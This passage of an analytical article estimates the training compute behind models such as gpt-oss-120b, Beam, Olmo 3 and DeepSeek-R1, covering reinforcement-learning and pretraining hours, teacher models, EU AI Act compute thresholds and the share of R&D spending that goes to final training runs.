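| DeepSeek-V3 | 343 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 84 trillion |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 558 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 137 trillion |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 648 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 159 trillion |
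| 40% of the FP8 peak | 792 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 194 trillion |

DeepSeek-V3 is the closest match because it is also a mixture of experts and was trained on a chip with the same peak speed. Estimates that assume 40 per cent of the FP8 peak, such as Nesov's higher one, require each GPU to run 2.3 times as fast as those that trained DeepSeek-V3, which is about as fast as an H100 can multiply BF16 matrices when it does nothing else.

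Assuming about 40 per cent utilization of a chip's FP8 peak probably overstates training compute. Developers often report utilization against the BF16 peak even when they train in FP8, as DeepSeek did. A figure of about 40 per cent may be realistic against the BF16 peak, but applying it to the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, doubles the estimate.

OpenAI may have beaten DeepSeek's speed, because its H100s had faster links and it had more time to improve its FP8 software. But gpt-oss-120b uses only about a seventh as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3, which leaves less arithmetic to keep the chips busy while data moves between them. A total of about 2 to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore seems more likely than Epoch AI's estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁴, although Epoch AI's stated interval covers both. At DeepSeek-V3's rate, the training run would be at about a quarter of the EU threshold, compared with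 about half under Epoch AI's estimate.

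## Training compute that the reported figure leaves out

OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b probably covers only pretraining, so even a perfect conversion would leave out other compute. The model also went through post-training, and other models may have written some of its training text. OpenAI must also have run experiments before settling on a recipe, on top of years of research on its closed models. All of this took GPU-hours, but only some of it is useful for judging what the model can do.

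### Why reinforcement learning takes so many hours

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, called rollouts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* estimates the compute as

RL compute = (2 + 2 + 6) × active parameters × rollout tokens

The total of 10 covers generating a token, scoring it with a reference copy of the model, and updating the model. Without a reference copy, the total is 8. The number of rollout tokens is the number of prompts, times the number of answers per prompt, including wrong ones, times the average length of a prompt and answer together.

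Suppose OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on 100,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout. The run would generate 8 billion tokens and use 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.01 per cent of the 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for pretraining. It would take about 290 H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak BF16 throughput.

Utilisation is far lower than 40 per cent in reinforcement learning, though. Memory speed usually limits text generation, and rollouts finish at different times, so some chips have to wait. The best public measurements are in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which tracked GPU-hours and power throughout the development of Olmo 3. The reasoning models' rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that updated the model spent about 75 per cent of their time waiting for rollouts.

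Olmo 3 32B Think took 96,561 H100-hours of post-training after the stages it shares with its non-reasoning sibling, which took 7,128. Think's updates processed 18.7 billion tokens. That required between 4.8 and 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1.5 per cent of what the chips could have done in those hours at their BF16 peak. Large pretraining runs on similar chips reach about a third of peak, so an hour of this post-training did roughly a twentieth as much useful arithmetic as an hour of pretraining. The percentage for reinforcement learning alone is probably a little higher, because the hours include a short stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. At 1.5 per cent of peak, the hypothetical gpt-oss run would take 7,700 H100-hours instead of 290.

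Analysts who convert between hours and operations therefore need a separate utilization for reinforcement learning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts this utilization at 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, and the appendix range fits Olmo better.

### Beam's reinforcement-learning run

Reflection used up to 1,920 GB300 chips to update Beam and 8,576 to generate rollouts, or about 10,500 in all. Four full weeks on that many chips would be 7.1 million GPU-hours. This is an upper limit, because the campaign ran as twelve separate jobs and the number of chips changed.

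Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the average utilization and useful share of time that Reflection reports, this would take about 3.0 million GPU-hours, close to the 3.2 million that 6,144 chips provide in 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taken more than twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

The reinforcement learning run probably took fewer operations than pretraining. Reflection doesn't give a token count for the run, but the production jobs processed more than 80 million rollouts, and the median rollout took about 12 minutes. If the model wrote 100 tokens a second without pausing, a 12-minute rollout would contain 72,000 tokens. At eight operations per active parameter per token, 80 million such rollouts would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the pretraining total. The average rollout would need about 220,000 tokens for the run to match pretraining.

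This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Waiting for tools would lower it, while the 2 per cent of rollouts that took over an hour would raise it. For much of the run, the chips also processed more new input tokens than they generated. Estimating from the hours is even less precise, because at 1 to 10 per cent utilization, 7.1 million GB300-hours could be anywhere from 5.7 × 10²³ to 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

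In its abstract, Reflection reports more than 100 million rollouts for the four-week run. Its detailed account reaches 100 million only by including trial runs and a later distillation stage. Many rollouts also ran commands in isolated test environments on more than 20 clusters separate from the GPU fleet. GPU-hours don't include that work.

### R1 and other published totals

DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 looks too high for 80 hours on 512 chips because it covers more than that run, as the supplementary document to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper shows. Training R1-Zero, an earlier model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 H800-hours. Creating fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 hours costs $294,000.

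The $294,000 training cost reported for R1 leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 started from. DeepSeek puts that cost at $5.576 million, which is about 95 per cent of the two models' combined training cost.

| Model | Hours of reinforcement learning | Hours of earlier training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indic reasoning model | 763 (H200) | 35,000, after the original model's training | 2% |
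| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and data creation | 147,000 (H800) | 2.66 million | 6% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, including preference training | 97,000 (H100) | 1.12 million | 9% |
| Beam | Up to 7.1 million (GB300) | 3.2 million | Up to 220% |

If the 2.1 million hours OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b are all pretraining, reinforcement learning would add about 120,000 hours at R1's ratio and could add as much as 4.6 million at Beam's. OpenAI's description of a "high-compute RL stage" suggests a higher ratio than R1's, but doesn't indicate how much higher.

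### Teacher models and synthetic data

A strict definition of the final training run would exclude all of Beam's reinforcement learning. Reflection used the reinforcement learning run to train an "agentic expert" for reasoning and tool use, and trained a second expert for conversation and safety. To make the released model, it took the version from before either expert's training, fine-tuned it partly on the experts' answers, and then trained it to match their token probabilities. The released model therefore learned from the agentic expert, which took up to 7.1 million hours to train. The released model scores 81.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and the agentic expert scores 80.6, so it would make little sense to leave out the expert's training when judging Beam's capability.

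The case for counting a teacher model's training compute is weaker when the teacher was built for other purposes or by another company. Suppose a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 generates 10 billion tokens of solutions for a student the size of gpt-oss-120b. Generating them takes 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That compute and the compute for training the student on them are both negligible compared with the student's pretraining. But the teacher's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so including it would more than double the student's total.

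The main reason to count the teacher model's training compute is that developers could otherwise hide most of the compute they used. A company could train a very large private model, distil it into a small one, and report only the compute used to train the small one. The small model would look much less capable than it was, and its reported compute might fall below a legal threshold.

One teacher model can serve hundreds of students, so adding its full training compute to each student's total would count the same operations hundreds of times. It would also add the same amount for a student trained on a thousand of the teacher's answers as for one trained on a billion. A developer that buys answers from a rival's service usually can't know how much compute went into the rival's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million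 exchanges from Claude. Claude generated the answers in those exchanges, so MiniMax's GPU-hours wouldn't include the compute used to produce them.

Naming the teacher model and stating how many tokens it supplied would be more useful for judging capability than adding its compute to the student's.

Generating the data can take a lot of compute, even without counting the teacher's training. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD MI250X chips to write training examples and filter out prompts that were too easy. These hours aren't comparable with H100-hours, partly because the team counts each chip as two GPUs. As a rough comparison, Morrison and colleagues attribute 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide to data generation and 647 tonnes to all the final training runs, so generating the data apparently used slightly more electricity than those runs.

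### What counts under EU law

The EU AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute. Recital 111 defines this as the computation used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models follow the same approach.

Reinforcement learning clearly counts under this definition, including the operations that generate rollouts. For Beam, adding the rough estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretraining gives 4.4 × 10²⁴, still less than half the threshold. The compute used to generate synthetic data counts too, but the recital doesn't mention the earlier training of the model that generated it. Abandoned experiments and routine evaluations don't enhance the released model, so the most natural reading excludes them.

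The guidelines let providers choose how to estimate the total, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer with good logs can probably estimate it that accurately, but an outsider with only GPU-hours usually can't, as the tenfold range for Beam's reinforcement learning shows.

Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less. But if another company had done the same reinforcement learning on Beam's pretrained model, it would have been very close to that threshold.

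### Failed runs and experiments

The Pythia project used 544,280 A100-hours. The team released two sets of models, and training each set took a quarter of that total. The other half went into earlier attempts that the team discarded.

The Indic model's developers give a more detailed account in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*.

| Stage | H200-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the new vocabulary | 139 | 0.3% |
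| Continued pretraining on 974 billion tokens | 25,147 | 47% |
| Continued pretraining on higher-quality text | 4,988 | 9% |
| Long-context training | 4,977 | 9% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 17,205 | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 | 1.4% |
| Conversion to FP8 | 8 | Under 0.1% |

The developers say they left out tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations (runs that change one ingredient to see whether it matters), machine translation of training data, and experimental branches. They don't give hours for any of these. One ablation, on the mix of languages, used 120 billion tokens, which would take about 3,100 hours at the speed of the main continued pretraining, or 6 per cent of the published total.

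The original training of Nemotron 3 Nano, the NVIDIA model the Indic project started from, is a much larger omission. At the same speed, each trillion tokens of NVIDIA's pretraining would have taken about 26,000 H200-hours, roughly as much as the project's longest stage.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar project to continue training two existing Apertus models. The logged training segments used about 2 million GPU-hours, but the project was allocated 9 million. The smaller figure leaves out post-training, evaluation, ablations, idle time and some unlogged phases. Allocated hours can overstate actual use, so the project itself used at most about 4.5 times the logged hours.

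The Olmo 3 accounts are more complete. Morrison and colleagues count 1.49 million H100-hours for the final training runs and 6.85 million for development, which includes ablations, failed runs and searches for good settings. Development was 82 per cent of the total. At two dollars an hour, the final runs would cost $3.0 million and the whole project $16.7 million, excluding data generation.

The final runs behind Olmo 3 32B Think add up to 1.22 million chip-hours. An independent check gives a similar total. The 56 days that Ettinger's team reported come to about 1.26 million chip-hours, after correcting for the period when pretraining used only half the chips.

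Development took a larger share of the hours in the shorter stages. It accounted for 68.5 per cent of hours in pretraining, 91 to 93 per cent in reinforcement learning, and 97.5 per cent in midtraining, where the team tested many data mixtures. Pretraining takes so much compute that a team can make only a few full-size attempts.

This share seems to have grown. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), a study of earlier models by some of the same researchers, put the impact of development at about 50 per cent of the impact of training, which would be a third of the two combined. Morrison and colleagues describe the earlier result as about half of total compute. The increase to 82 per cent is large from either figure.

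If OpenAI had used as much development compute per hour of pretraining as the Olmo team did, gpt-oss-120b's total would be about 6.7 million hours instead of 2.1 million. OpenAI could reuse what it had learned from its closed models, so development specific to gpt-oss may have taken much less compute. There is also no obvious way to divide an experiment's compute among the several models it helped.

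### The developer's wider research

Company accounts cover all research at once, so shared experiments don't have to be divided between models. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute in 2024 with the estimated cost of the final training runs for its released models.

Press reports put OpenAI's spending on training compute at $3 billion and on research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years at $1 billion each, which makes research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final training runs' share would fall from about 10 per cent to 8. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter of that year.

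For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That comes to between 86 million and 396 million H100-hours, or 41 to 189 times the figure for gpt-oss-120b. For most other models, Epoch AI estimated compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. It knew so little about the post-training of OpenAI's reasoning models that it assumed post-training used anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent of the base model's compute.

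Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later. They converted those models' FLOP into dollars, using ranges for utilization and the price of a GPU-hour, and ran 50,000 simulations to combine the uncertainties.

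| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The finding that final runs are a minority of spending seems reliable, since it holds for three companies of very different sizes. The differences between the companies are less reliable. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12 per cent, but that is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo research.

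These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations. This would make the gap between development and final runs smaller in FLOP than in dollars, not larger as Morrison and colleagues write.

The reported training hours for gpt-oss-120b cost an estimated $4.2 million, less than 0.1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The model probably benefited from research that cost far more than its own training.

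### Capability, cost and replication

Any compute total meant to indicate capability should include post-training, because post-training changes the model directly. Over the last 21 per cent of its reinforcement learning, Beam's agentic expert went from solving 35 per cent of tasks on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, to solving 41 per cent. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a period when it trained on no search tasks.

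Compute used for reinforcement learning isn't interchangeable with compute used for pretraining, though. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tests this with small models trained to play chess. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more text improved faster. As total compute grew, the share used for reinforcement learning in the best runs of a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5 to 32 per cent. The numbers may differ for language models, but a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed a similar benefit from longer pretraining. Separate totals for the two stages would therefore be more informative than their sum.

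Experiments affect a model's capability only through the training recipe they lead to. If two developers do the same final run on the same data, they should get equally good models, even if one used ten times as much compute to find the recipe. Counting experiments as part of training compute would therefore make the less efficient developer's model look more capable. Experiments do matter when estimating the resources needed to develop a model first, and when judging who could have built it without help.

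The compute needed to replicate a model depends on how much of its recipe is public. A developer reusing Olmo 3's published recipe and data would need something like the 1.49 million hours of the final runs, while one starting from scratch might need the full 8.34 million plus the data generation. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders' experiments. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, so three companies are too few to show how much of the research a follower can skip.
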